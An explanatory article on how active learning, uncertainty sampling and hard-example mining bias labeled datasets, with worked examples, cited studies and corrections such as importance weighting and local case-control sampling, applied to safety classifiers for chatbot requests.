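# Sampling bias from active learning and hard-example mining, and what it predicts for AI safety datasets

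## How examples are chosen for labeling

Active learning is a way to train a machine-learning model with fewer human labels by using the model's current state to choose which examples people label next. Labeling is slow and expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking the phonemes in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours. Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the time and expense, but examples picked because a model was uncertain about them no longer resemble the cases the model will handle in use. When the selection rule causes this difference, it is called sampling bias. This matters for AI safety because developers often build safety datasets from failures and contested cases, then train on them or use them to estimate failure rates.

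Suppose a company that runs a chatbot wants a classifier that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It has a log of a million user requests and can pay people to label 1,000 of them. The log is the pool, the unlabeled collection from which the team picks examples to label. The population distribution is the mix of requests the classifier will receive once it is running. The pool is close to the population only if users keep sending similar requests.

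A loss function gives each prediction a number for how bad it was; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0. The risk is the average loss over the population distribution. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, write it as

r = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

where x is a request, y its true label, f the classifier, L the loss and E the average over the population. Nobody can compute r directly, since most requests have no label and future ones do not exist yet. What the team can compute is the average loss on its labeled sample,

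R̃ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M) / M

with M = 1,000. Training pushes this number down, and people report it as a measure of quality, so a good deal depends on how well it stands in for r.

The average loss on a uniform random sample is a good estimate of the risk. Every request in the log has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled, so over many possible draws the sample's total loss averages a thousandth of the pool's. The sample also has a thousandth as many requests, 1,000 instead of a million, so its average loss equals the pool average in expectation. If the pool is itself a random draw from the population, the sample average also equals the risk in expectation, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Any single sample will still be slightly off. For a classifier that errs on 5% of requests, an estimate from 1,000 random labels typically misses by about 0.7 percentage points, as often too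 high as too low. Farquhar and colleagues add that the model must not have learned from the same labels, or it will look better on them than it is.

Most randomly chosen examples teach a classifier very little. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, pointed out that if one text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none (the chance is about 61%). Safety categories can be rarer still. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no self-harm about two-thirds of the time.

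### The active learning loop

Methods differ in detail, but most follow a scheme that Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, sets out in a few lines:

1. Label a few items from the pool at random.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
3. Label the unlabeled item nearest the classifier's decision boundary, or the one that some other score ranks as most uncertain.
4. Go back to step 2 until the money runs out.

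The usual choice for step 3 is uncertainty sampling, Lewis and Gale's name for labeling the examples the current model is least sure about. They tested it on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten rare topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.49% of the headlines. Each run began with three headlines known to belong to the topic. In each of the 249 rounds that followed, the program picked four headlines with estimated probabilities near 0.5. At best, the method needed 500 times fewer labels to reach a given quality, and the three known headlines helped. Lewis and Gale warned that without those starting examples, there might be a long stretch of random labeling before a rare topic turned up.

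Markov and colleagues tested this loop at a larger scale on OpenAI's content filter. In each round, they scored 500,000 production requests and selected about 2,000 for labeling. They chose some at random from all the requests, some at random from those with high scores, and some because their scores were closest to 0.5. About 40% of the selected requests contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a purely random batch. For threatening hate speech the rates were 0.67% and 0.03%, so 2,000 labels would yield about 13 examples instead of fewer than one. After three rounds, the filter had improved more in every category on a validation set from production traffic than a filter trained on randomly chosen requests.

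In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and found that uncertainty sampling was still the dominant method among 33 recent annotation projects. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, started with a small batch chosen by clustering to cover the pool. Its builders then chose roughly four fifths of the items in each language using a score that combined the entropy of a language model's predictions with a measure of diversity.

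*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, describes methods in which the model writes new examples for labeling instead of choosing them from a pool. Early attempts to generate examples went badly. In a 1992 handwriting experiment that Settles recounts, the learner produced hybrid characters that no human could name.

### Scoring uncertainty

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a request the probabilities 0.6 for harmless, 0.3 for harassment and 0.1 for a threat. Least confidence is one minus the top probability, here 0.4. Margin is the gap between the top two probabilities, here 0.3, and a smaller gap means higher uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p·log₂ p over all the labels, here 1.30 bits out of a maximum of 1.58.

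The scores can disagree about which request to label. A second request with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 comes out as follows.

| Prediction | Least confidence (higher = less sure) | Margin (lower = less sure) | Entropy (higher = less sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 bits |
| 0.5 / 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |

Least confidence and margin would select the second request for labeling, because the classifier can hardly separate its two leading labels. Entropy would select the first, because the classifier has nearly ruled out one label for the second. With only two labels, as Settles notes, all three scores pick the item with a probability closest to 0.5.

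Query by committee replaces the single classifier with several models trained on the same labels. The item on which their votes differ most is labeled next.

### What careful choice can buy

The best argument for active learning is a toy problem from Dasgupta. Each item is a point on a line, and points above some cut-off have one label while points below it have the other. The problem is separable, meaning that some available classifier makes no mistakes. If the points to label are chosen at random, a learner needs about a million labels to place the cut-off with an error rate of at most one in a million.

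An active learner instead gathers a million unlabeled points, sorts them and requests the label of the middle one. If that point lies above the cut-off, so does everything to its right, and half a million labels can be inferred. The learner repeats this on the remaining half until it finds the cut-off. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 labels are enough. Those 20 points cluster around the cut-off and don't represent the population, but the skew does no harm because the other labels can be inferred from them.

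The exponential saving depends on both assumptions. If the true cut-off lies at the 30th percentile and an annotator gets the first answer wrong, the search moves into the wrong half, cannot return, and ends at the 50th percentile with an error of 20%. If no perfect cut-off exists, even careful algorithms lose the exponential saving when they aim for an error close to the best achievable. In Dasgupta's account, they then save only a roughly constant factor. When the best classifier errs on 5% of cases, that factor is at most about twenty on the hardest distributions, which is still useful.

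Measured gains from choosing examples by uncertainty are smaller than Settles's toy problem suggests, and they vary. For classifying messages as about baseball or hockey, Settles reports 81% accuracy after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty and 73% after 30 random ones. In the better-known toy problem, which uses two clouds of artificial points, the figures are 90% and 70%. That problem is best treated as an illustration, because its random sample was an unlucky one: the clouds are far enough apart that the ideal line classifies about 98% of the points correctly.

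Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method at Google Ads that looks for pairs of similar ads to which a language model has given opposite labels and sends those pairs to experts. After training on fewer than 500 expert-labeled ads, the larger of two models agreed with the experts more than it did after training on about 100,000 crowd labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its score rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model's agreement barely changed. But the experts' labels were also better than the crowd's, and the test ads were chosen by the same process, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of ads.

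### Other ways of choosing

Hard-example mining trains the model more on already labeled examples that it gets wrong or barely right. Lewis and Gale saw uncertainty sampling as a related method for unlabeled data, where the classifier has to estimate which examples it gets wrong.

In adversarial data collection, people write new examples to try to make a model fail. These examples are not drawn from an existing pool, so they have no selection probability, meaning the chance that a selection rule picks a particular example.

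Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its failures. When OpenAI's staff tried this on their content filter, they found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were short tweets.

A disputed decision is one that was reviewed because someone contested it or because reviewers disagreed. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on items that outside annotators and internal auditors had labeled differently, and rewrote the labeling instructions afterwards.

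### Four effects of a choosing rule

All of these rules distort a dataset, but in ways that call for different remedies, and one rule can do several things at once.

The share of undesired content in OpenAI's batches rose from 3.4% to 40% because the selection rule changed the mix of texts. The rule had access only to the requests and the model's scores for them, so it could not change how annotators would label a given text. A text that annotators would call hateful seven times out of ten has the same odds in the chosen set, but such texts appear there far more often. This change in mix can have a large effect on an average. A filter that misses 30% of undesired texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others has an error rate of 2.0% when 3.4% of texts are undesired and 12.6% when 40% are.

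A selection rule can also change the label odds for a given input, if it depends on the label or on something that tracks the label. If 10 of 100 near-identical requests are harmful and a classifier calls all 100 harmless, a mining rule that keeps the 10 errors and only 10 of the 90 correct answers raises the harmful share from one in ten to one in two. A model trained on the result will learn the higher rate. Whether a rule changes the label odds or only the mix of inputs depends on what the model sees. If reviewers pick requests by the sender's account history while the classifier reads only the text, their selection shifts the label odds for a given text, even though nobody looked at a label.

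Some rules favor ambiguous or mislabeled items. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the classifier's training data included nothing similar, or that competent people would disagree about the case, and no uncertainty score can distinguish the two. Hard-example mining similarly can't separate hard items from mislabeled ones. In the newswire data of Lewis and Gale, the headline "Taxes: Savings Bonds" was labeled as not belonging to the topic "bonds" because a database field had cut its keyword short. A good classifier's prediction will differ from that label every time, so a mining rule will keep selecting the headline for training. Markov and colleagues used such disagreements to find and correct wrong labels. They flagged training items whose labels differed from a separately trained model's predictions, audited a share of them, and sent the whole flagged group for relabeling if more than 30%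 of the audited items were wrong.

Finally, a selection rule can give some cases no chance of being labeled. A strict ranking that always takes the 1,000 most uncertain requests excludes all the others, including those on which the classifier is confident and wrong. Importance weights, multipliers that restore each chosen example's share in the population, cannot correct for examples that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then falls short of the risk by the total loss on the ignored cases divided by the size of the pool. If a rule never selects from 50,000 of a million requests and the classifier errs on a fifth of those, the estimated error rate is one percentage point too low. More labels need not help, as Dasgupta shows with an example of four groups of points on a line, one of which the learner never samples. As a simple fix, Farquhar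 and colleagues suggest ignoring the ranking with some small fixed probability and labeling an item drawn uniformly from the pool.

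## How choosing uncertain examples leaves regions unseen

Uncertainty sampling changes the mix of inputs and leaves the label odds for each input alone. If p(x) is the population density of an input x, and s(x) is its selection probability, the chosen inputs have the density

q(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Z

where Z is the average of s(x) over the population. Dividing by Z makes q add up to one. Suppose 2% of the requests in a chatbot's log lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, and a rule labels one in 100 of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. The borderline requests then make up about 67% of the labeled set.

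A classifier trained on that set minimizes its average loss under q instead of p. This does little harm if the model can represent the true relation between inputs and labels, because the best prediction for a request depends on the probability of each label for that request, which the selection rule doesn't change. The model learns sparsely labeled regions less precisely at first, but with enough labels its predictions there become accurate.

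A misspecified model, one too simple to represent the true relation, has to make errors somewhere. Training pushes those errors into regions with few labeled examples, where they add least to the loss, even if much of the population lies there. Regions where s(x) is zero contribute nothing to the training loss, so any prediction there fits the labels equally well, and even a flexible model can fail.

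### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta's example of sampling bias combines a misspecified model with a region that never gets a label. The data form four groups on a line, and the learner can only choose a cut-off, labeling everything above it positive and everything below it negative. Dasgupta specifies the groups' shares and labels, but their positions are illustrative.

| Group | Share of population | Position | True labels |
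|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 to 1 | negative |
| B | 5% | 1.2 to 1.4 | positive |
| C | 5% | 3 to 7 | negative below 5, positive above |
| D | 45% | 9 to 10 | positive |

No cut-off is right everywhere. The best one lies between A and B and errs only on the lower half of C, which is 2.5% of the population. Now run uncertainty sampling, with the learner placing its cut-off halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive it has seen:

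1. The random starting labels all come from A and D. The highest negative is at 0.9 and the lowest positive at 9.3, so the cut-off goes to 5.1.
2. The learner requests the label of the point nearest 5.1. It lies in C and is positive, and the cut-off moves to 3.0.
3. The point nearest 3.0 is at the lower edge of C and is negative. Every cut-off that fits the labels now lies above 3.0, so the learner classes all of B as negative.
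4. The cut-off moves to 4.05, then 4.58, 4.84, 4.97 and 5.03, and closes in on 5.

With the cut-off at 5, the classifier gets all of B wrong, an error rate of 5%. Further labels only refine the cut-off, because every new request falls in C. Uncertainty sampling is therefore not consistent, meaning that even with unlimited labels it doesn't converge to the best available classifier. The error can't be detected from the labeled set, because the final cut-off agrees with every label in it.

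The outcome depends on the starting labels. A random seed set of n labels has no examples from B with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 labels, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, 50 random labels miss it 78% of the time, and it takes about 600 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

The learner can still settle on the wrong cut-off when the seed set includes a point from B. If the seeds contain one point from B and one negative point from C, every cut-off misclassifies at least one of them, and the learner may start near 5. Each new negative label from C is then evidence against lowering the cut-off to the best position. Among the selected points, the share misclassified by a cut-off at 5 is proportional to 5% times the selection probability in B, and the share misclassified by the best cut-off is proportional to 2.5% times the selection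 probability in C. Training on the unweighted labels therefore leads to the wrong cut-off whenever the rule is more than twice as likely to select a given point in C as a given point in B, even if every region has a nonzero selection probability.

### Convergence to the wrong boundary

*Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) shows that uncertainty sampling does settle on a boundary, at least in a simple case. The learner in this case also classifies points on a line. It estimates the average position of each of two classes and puts the boundary halfway between them. In each round it requests a label for a point exactly on the boundary and adds that point to whichever class the annotator names.

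Suppose the averages are −1 and 1, each from three examples, so the boundary is at 0. If the annotator assigns the new point, at 0, to the left-hand class, that class's average moves to −0.75 and the gap between the averages shrinks from 2 to 1.75. Every later label also pulls one average toward the other, so each gap lies inside the one before it. In round t the gap loses at least a fraction 1/(2(m + t + 1)) of its length, where m is the number of starting examples per class. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the gap shrinks to zero and the boundary converges to a single point.

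That point need not be the true boundary. Once either average crosses the true boundary, no later gap contains the boundary and the learner cannot recover. This can happen when the classes overlap, because a point on either side of the boundary may get either label. When the classes occupy separate stretches of the line, every point gets the correct label for its side, so neither average crosses the boundary and the learner is consistent.

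Penzel and colleagues simulated both overlapping and separate classes. With overlapping bell curves, the chance that the true boundary was still reachable fell over 500 rounds, and it fell faster the more the classes overlapped. Uncertainty sampling did slightly better than random sampling for the first few rounds and worse from then on. With separate classes, uncertainty sampling did better than random sampling. Drawing from a pool of 25,000 points instead of generating points on the boundary made almost no difference.

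The result depends on the choice of learner. An average position depends directly on where the labeled points came from, so a change in the input density distorts it. Methods such as logistic regression estimate the odds of each label at each point, and the proof doesn't carry over to them directly. Penzel and colleagues offer the result as a first step toward explaining why uncertainty sampling often disappoints with deep networks.

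### Missed clusters in text

Groups like B occur in real document collections. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) found in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters newswire corpus were in clusters that the learner had missed after 100 rounds. They argued that the bias of an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a class at all, and gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes the bias.

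The same researchers called this the missed cluster effect and tried to reduce it a year later. In *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) ran uncertainty sampling on 43 Reuters categories, starting each time from five relevant and five irrelevant documents. For one category, a classifier trained on every available label had a recall of 77%, meaning it found 77% of the relevant documents. After 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling, recall was 54%. In another category, 84% of the documents the actively trained classifier flagged were relevant, but it found only 23% of the relevant documents, so someone who checked only the flagged documents would have thought it was working well.

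To fix this, they ran 50 ordinary rounds and then chose only from documents containing at least one of ten terms typical of the documents labeled so far. In the category with 54% recall, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the pool, and recall rose to about 69%. Across all categories, the average relative gain was only 5%. The smallest categories, where random labels help least, gained nothing.

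An active learner can overlook an entire class as well as a cluster within one. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) trained models to tag names of people and terms for malignant disease in a corpus that combined news with biomedical text. They started one run from 20 sentences that contained neither. The learner found the disease terms, which were common, but ignored the names, which were rare, for more than 4,000 words. If they had stopped before that point, performance on the disease terms would have looked respectable.

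When the learner chose whole sentences instead of single words, the blind spot lasted longer in that corpus, almost 30,000 words, because no sentence contained both kinds of entity. In two ordinary corpora, 26% and 31% of sentences that mentioned the common kind also mentioned the rare one. Annotators who labeled whole sentences there also labeled some rare examples by chance, which protected the learner from poor starting sets.

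### Rare classes and keyword searches

Language models are first trained on large amounts of general text, which might already separate the missing clusters. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether this happens for target classes that make up about 1% of a collection. At that rate, 1,000 random labels yield about ten examples, so people usually find their first examples with a keyword search, which finds only the part of the class that uses the keywords. In Silcock and Löwe's example, "birth control" looks like a precise search term for news about contraception, but articles that use it lean heavily toward Catholic perspectives.

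To measure the effect, they built starting sets that each left out a known part of the target category. The harder task was to find hate speech against religious groups among 39,488 social media comments, of which 1.34% qualified. The starting set had 50 qualifying comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 others. It contained no hate speech against Jews, Christians, Hindus, Buddhists, Mormons, atheists or other religious groups, which made up 63 of the 110 qualifying comments in the test set. The easier task was to find world and sports news in a set of news articles, and its starting set contained world news but no sports news.

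Silcock and Löwe then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, over ten rounds of 100 labels with each of nine selection methods, repeating every run 25 times. Least confidence picked the comments with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. Core-Set picked those farthest from any labeled comment in the model's internal representation. Discriminative active learning trained a second classifier to tell labeled from unlabeled comments and picked those it rated most likely to be unlabeled. A class-balanced version drew half of each batch from comments the model predicted were hateful and half from the rest.

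The table shows how much of the missing subgroups each final classifier found. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | News: recall on missing subgroup | Hate speech: recall on missing subgroups | Hate speech: recall on comments aimed at Muslims | Hate speech: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
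| Least confidence | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Core-Set | 90% | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative | 91% | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |
| Discriminative, class-balanced | 91% | 37% | 34% | 0.18 |

The gap in the starting set hardly mattered on the news task, where all eight active methods found between 86% and 91% of the sports articles. On the hate speech task, however, least confidence found only 2% of the comments from the missing subgroups, about one in 63, and random sampling did much better. Only 39% of the qualifying comments that least confidence chose for labeling came from the missing subgroups, compared with 93% for the discriminative method.

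The starting set explains only part of this failure. Least confidence found only 10% of the comments aimed at Muslims, the group it had started with. When the starting set covered all the religions, it found 5% of the whole class. So the classifier was poor throughout, and worst on the subgroups missing from the starting set. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a classifier has to separate the target class fairly well before its uncertainty is useful for finding the rest of the class.

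The discriminative method ignores the classifier's probabilities, so misplaced confidence doesn't stop it from finding the missing subgroups. Core-Set ignores them too, but it did no better than random sampling on those subgroups, and the experiments don't show why. On the news task, the discriminative method selected 83 target articles and reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 219 articles and 0.73 for least confidence. Precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2 for every method. The experiments used only two datasets and one small model, and their starting sets were more completely biased than those a real keyword search would produce.

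### Requesting labels wherever good classifiers disagree

In the four-group example, the learner relied on a single classifier, which was confidently wrong about B. A safer rule keeps track of every classifier that could still be the best one and requests a label whenever they disagree. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised such a rule for separable data, where some available classifier makes no mistakes. Dasgupta calls it CAL, after their initials. For each item that arrives, it works as follows:

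1. Check whether the classifiers that fit all the labels so far disagree about the item.
2. If they disagree, request the label and drop the classifiers that got it wrong.
3. If they all agree, record the label they agree on and request nothing.

The program can check whether the surviving classifiers disagree about a new item without listing them. It fits one classifier with the item labeled positive and another with it labeled negative. If both fits succeed without an error, the surviving classifiers disagree.

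Most real data are not separable, and CAL would soon have no classifiers left. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, extended the rule to that case, and their version goes by DHM. For each new item:

1. Fit the best classifier that calls the item positive and the best one that calls it negative. Both must agree with every label inferred so far and make as few errors as possible on the labels that annotators supplied.
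2. If only one of the two fits is possible, infer the label that goes with it.
3. Otherwise compare the error rates of the two classifiers on everything seen so far. If one is better by more than a tolerance, infer its label.
4. If the difference is within the tolerance, request the label.

The tolerance comes from a statistical bound and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items seen.

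With the four groups, the first few items probably come from A and D, so every cut-off between them remains possible. When the first item from B arrives, a cut-off at 1.1 and a cut-off at 5 give it different labels, so DHM requests its label. Over time, the cut-off at 5 mislabels 5% of items and the cut-off at 1.1 mislabels 2.5%. If the tolerance were two standard errors, DHM would need about 480 items to reject the cut-off at 5. Only about 48 of those would come from B and C, where DHM would request most of its labels.

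After that, DHM infers positive labels throughout C, including the half that is negative. The wrong labels don't change the ranking of the surviving classifiers. Those classifiers all agree with every inferred label, so each mistake shifts their measured errors by the same amount. Every item gets a label, requested or inferred, so the labeled data also keeps the population's mix of inputs.

How many labels this saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. The usual measure is the disagreement coefficient, θ. For each r, consider the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the population. Their region of disagreement is the part of the population on which at least two of them differ, and θ is the largest ratio of that region's share to r. For cut-offs on a line, a classifier within r of the best can lie on either side of it, so the region of disagreement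 covers 2r of the population and θ is 2.

Rare classes are much less favorable for active learning. Suppose the positives form an interval that holds 1% of the population, and the learner can choose any interval. A tiny interval anywhere on the line differs from the right one on little more than 1% of cases. Every case falls inside some of these tiny intervals and outside others, so θ is at least 100. Once the learner has located the positives, the relevant θ drops to 4. Finding them is the hard part, and the same is true of keyword searches and random seeds.

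The label bounds use three more quantities. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way (for cut-offs it is 1), ν is the error rate of the best classifier, and ε is how close to it the learner has to come. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the bounds are:

| | Random labels | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separable data (CAL) | d/ε | θ · d · log(1/ε) |
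| General data (DHM) | d/ε + dν/ε² | θ · (d · log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²) |

For cut-offs with a best error of 5% and a target within 0.1 percentage points of it, the formulas give about 51,000 labels with random sampling and about 5,000 with DHM. No active learner can avoid the dν²/ε² term on every distribution.

These guarantees are hard to achieve in practice. For each item, DHM must twice find the classifier with the fewest errors, and no efficient way to do this is known for linear classifiers with many inputs. The statistical bounds behind the tolerance are usually loose, so the tolerance stays too wide and the learner requests far too many labels. Dasgupta ran a ten-dimensional test with an ideal tolerance, calculated from the best classifier's true performance, which nobody would know in practice. DHM requested labels for fewer than 70 of the 500 items, but it had no advantage over labeling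 randomly chosen items until the error rate fell to about 8%, when the best possible rate was 5%. Learning is harder still when labels are unreliable mainly near the boundary, because the region of disagreement becomes noisier as it shrinks.

### Sampling within clusters

In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu used the structure of the pool, instead of a set of classifiers, to find regions to label. Their method groups the unlabeled items into a tree of clusters, from one that holds everything down to single items, and then follows three rules. The learner chooses a cluster but labels a random item from it. Clusters can split but never merge. How a cluster splits can't depend on the labels, so the tree has to be built before labeling starts.

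Because the learner labels items drawn at random from each cluster, it can estimate how mixed the cluster's labels are, with a margin of error. It then requests more labels from mixed clusters and fewer from pure ones. When the labeling budget runs out, it gives every item the majority label of its cluster.

Suppose the first split in the four-group example separates A and B from C and D. In the left-hand cluster, which contains A and B, one item in ten belongs to B. If the learner labels 29 random items from that cluster, the chance that it misses B is less than 5%. Once a positive label appears, the cluster counts as mixed, and the learner keeps sampling it and splits it into A and B.

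The method works well only if the clusters line up with the labels. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, about 400 labels were enough to find a set of clusters whose majority labels were wrong for at most 12% of the images. The advantage over random sampling faded later, when the remaining clusters contained threes, fives and eights that look alike. If harmful and harmless requests use the same words and end up in the same clusters, the method helps little. It also needs many labels to detect small pockets within a cluster. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of a cluster is different, it needs 59 identical labels from that cluster.

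### Reserving a share for random labels

The easiest safeguard to set up is to choose a fixed share of the labels at random from the whole pool, which gives every region some chance of selection without a tree or a special fitting procedure. But a random share doesn't correct the classifier by itself. If 100 of 1,000 labels in the four-group example are random, about five of them fall in B. The other 900 are near 5, and about 450 of those are negative. A cut-off at 5 gets about five labels wrong and the best cut-off gets more than 450 wrong, so ordinary training still picks 5.

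The missing step is to weight the labels. Langford's lecture slides *Active Learning* give the condition for consistency, which is that every example has a nonzero probability of being labeled and each label is weighted in proportion to the inverse of that probability. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford developed this scheme in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*.

Random labels also use money that could buy more informative ones. Levonian, Lee and colleagues, in *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, simulated people labeling text and found a trade-off between improving a classifier and getting an unbiased estimate of how good it is. Common regions need few random labels. If one label in ten is drawn at random, about 590 labels in total give a 95% chance of at least one from a region the size of B. For a category as rare as self-harm in OpenAI's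 traffic, at 0.04% of prompts, the same chance takes about 7,500 random labels, or 75,000 in total.

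## How mining hard examples shifts the label odds

Hard-example mining, unlike uncertainty sampling, uses each example's label to decide whether to keep it, so it can change the label odds for a given input. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change.

### From face detection to focal loss

Mining began in computer vision. A program that looks for faces slides a small window over an image and decides at each position whether it contains a face. Almost every window shows background, and Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, noted how difficult it is to pick background examples by hand, since they have to cover everything that is not a face. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, let the detector's own mistakes supply them. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors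 with Online Hard Example Mining*, describe the procedure, known as bootstrapping:

1. Train the detector on all the faces and a small random set of background windows.
2. Run it on more images and collect the background windows that it takes for faces.
3. Add these false alarms to the training set, train again, and repeat.

For a support vector machine, a form of this procedure provably reaches the same solution as training on all the data. The machine's loss is exactly zero on any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so dropping those examples doesn't change the solution. The usual loss for neural networks never reaches exactly zero, and Shrivastava and colleagues note that the version of bootstrapping for other models has no convergence proof.

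Their method, online hard example mining, selects examples within each training step. They applied it to Fast R-CNN, a neural network that classifies about 2,000 candidate regions per image. Each step computes the loss for every region in two images, skips any region that overlaps heavily with a higher-loss one, and updates the model on the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image. The standard training procedure had instead sampled regions at random, with a quota of one object region for every three background regions. Removing that quota lowered the standard procedure's accuracy by about 3 points, while online mining needed no quota.

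Mean average precision measures how well a detector ranks real objects above false alarms, on a scale to 100. Mining raised it from 67.2 to 69.9 on the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark and from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 edition. On the harder COCO benchmark, with a stricter measure, the score rose from 19.7 to 22.6. When the researchers trained on 2,048 regions per step without selecting the hard ones, the VOC 2007 score reached 68.7, so more than half of the gain there may have come from using more regions.

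Focal loss keeps every example and shrinks the loss on the easy ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, define it as

FL = −(1 − pₜ)^γ · log(pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and γ sets how strongly easy examples are discounted. With γ = 0 it is the ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, an example at pₜ = 0.9 gets a hundredth of its ordinary loss and one at 0.1 keeps 81% of it. Under the ordinary loss, a thousand easy background windows at 0.9 add up to 105, against 2.3 for one missed object at 0.1. Under focal loss the figures are 1.05 and 1.87. Lin and colleagues trained a detector that scores about 100,000 locations per image and got 36.0 on COCO with focal loss, compared with 32.8 for the best variant of online hard example mining that they tried.

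Focal loss also changes which prediction minimizes the loss. If 10% of a group of indistinguishable requests are harmful, ordinary log loss is lowest when the model gives each request a 10% chance of being harmful. Focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 31%. If 1% are harmful, it is lowest at about 15%. The groups stay in the same order, so ranking measures like average precision don't change, but the model's output can no longer be read as the probability that a request is harmful.

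### The size of the shift

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, −2.2 for 10% and −4.6 for 1%. Write s(x, 1) for the probability that the rule keeps a harmful example with input x, and s(x, 0) for the probability that it keeps a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the harmful share of the kept examples at x is

P(harmful | x, kept) = P(harmful | x) · s(x, 1) / P(kept | x)

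The harmless share has the same form, with s(x, 0) in place of s(x, 1). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(kept | x), and taking logs gives

log-odds in the chosen set = true log-odds + log( s(x, 1) / s(x, 0) )

Under uncertainty sampling, both labels have the same selection probability at any given input, so the last term is log 1, or zero. The mining rule that kept every error and one in nine correct answers raised the harmful share from one in ten to one in two. For that rule, the term is log 9, or 2.2.

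If the input settles the label, the true odds are close to zero or to infinity, and a moderate shift hardly changes them. This probably explains why the skew did so little damage in object detection, where a clear picture of a car leaves no doubt about the label. Shrivastava and colleagues found that mining gave a lower average loss than any other procedure they tried, measured over all the regions in the training images, including those that mining had skipped. Requests to a chatbot are less clear-cut, because annotators may label the same text differently.

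### Keeping what surprises a pilot model

If the selection probabilities are known, the shift is known too and can be subtracted. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, built a sampling method on this. It starts from a pilot, a rough first model such as yesterday's version of a classifier that a team refits every day. The rule keeps each labeled example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. If the pilot gives a request a probability p̃ of being harmful, the rule keeps it with probability 1 − p̃ if its label is harmful and p̃ if its label is harmless. The log ratio of the two is minus the pilot's log-odds, so

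log-odds in the chosen set = true log-odds − pilot's log-odds

With an accurate pilot the right-hand side is zero, and the kept set is split 50/50 between the two labels at every input.

Suppose a log holds 10,000 requests, 1% of them violate a policy, and the pilot correctly gives each request a 1% chance of being a violation. The rule keeps 99 of the 100 violating requests (99%) and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones (1%), which raises the log-odds of a violation from about −4.6 to 0. A classifier trained on these 198 requests and used without correction would give every request a 50% chance of being a violation. In a chatbot, that would produce over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

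Adding the pilot's log-odds to the new model's output corrects the shift. Here that gives 0 − 4.60, which is 1% again. The correction also works when the pilot is wrong. If 3% of the requests were violations and the pilot still gave 1%, the rule would keep 297 violating and 97 harmless requests, with log-odds of 1.12. Adding −4.60 gives −3.48, which is 3%. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input features, so the correction can be made by adding the pilot's coefficients to the new ones.

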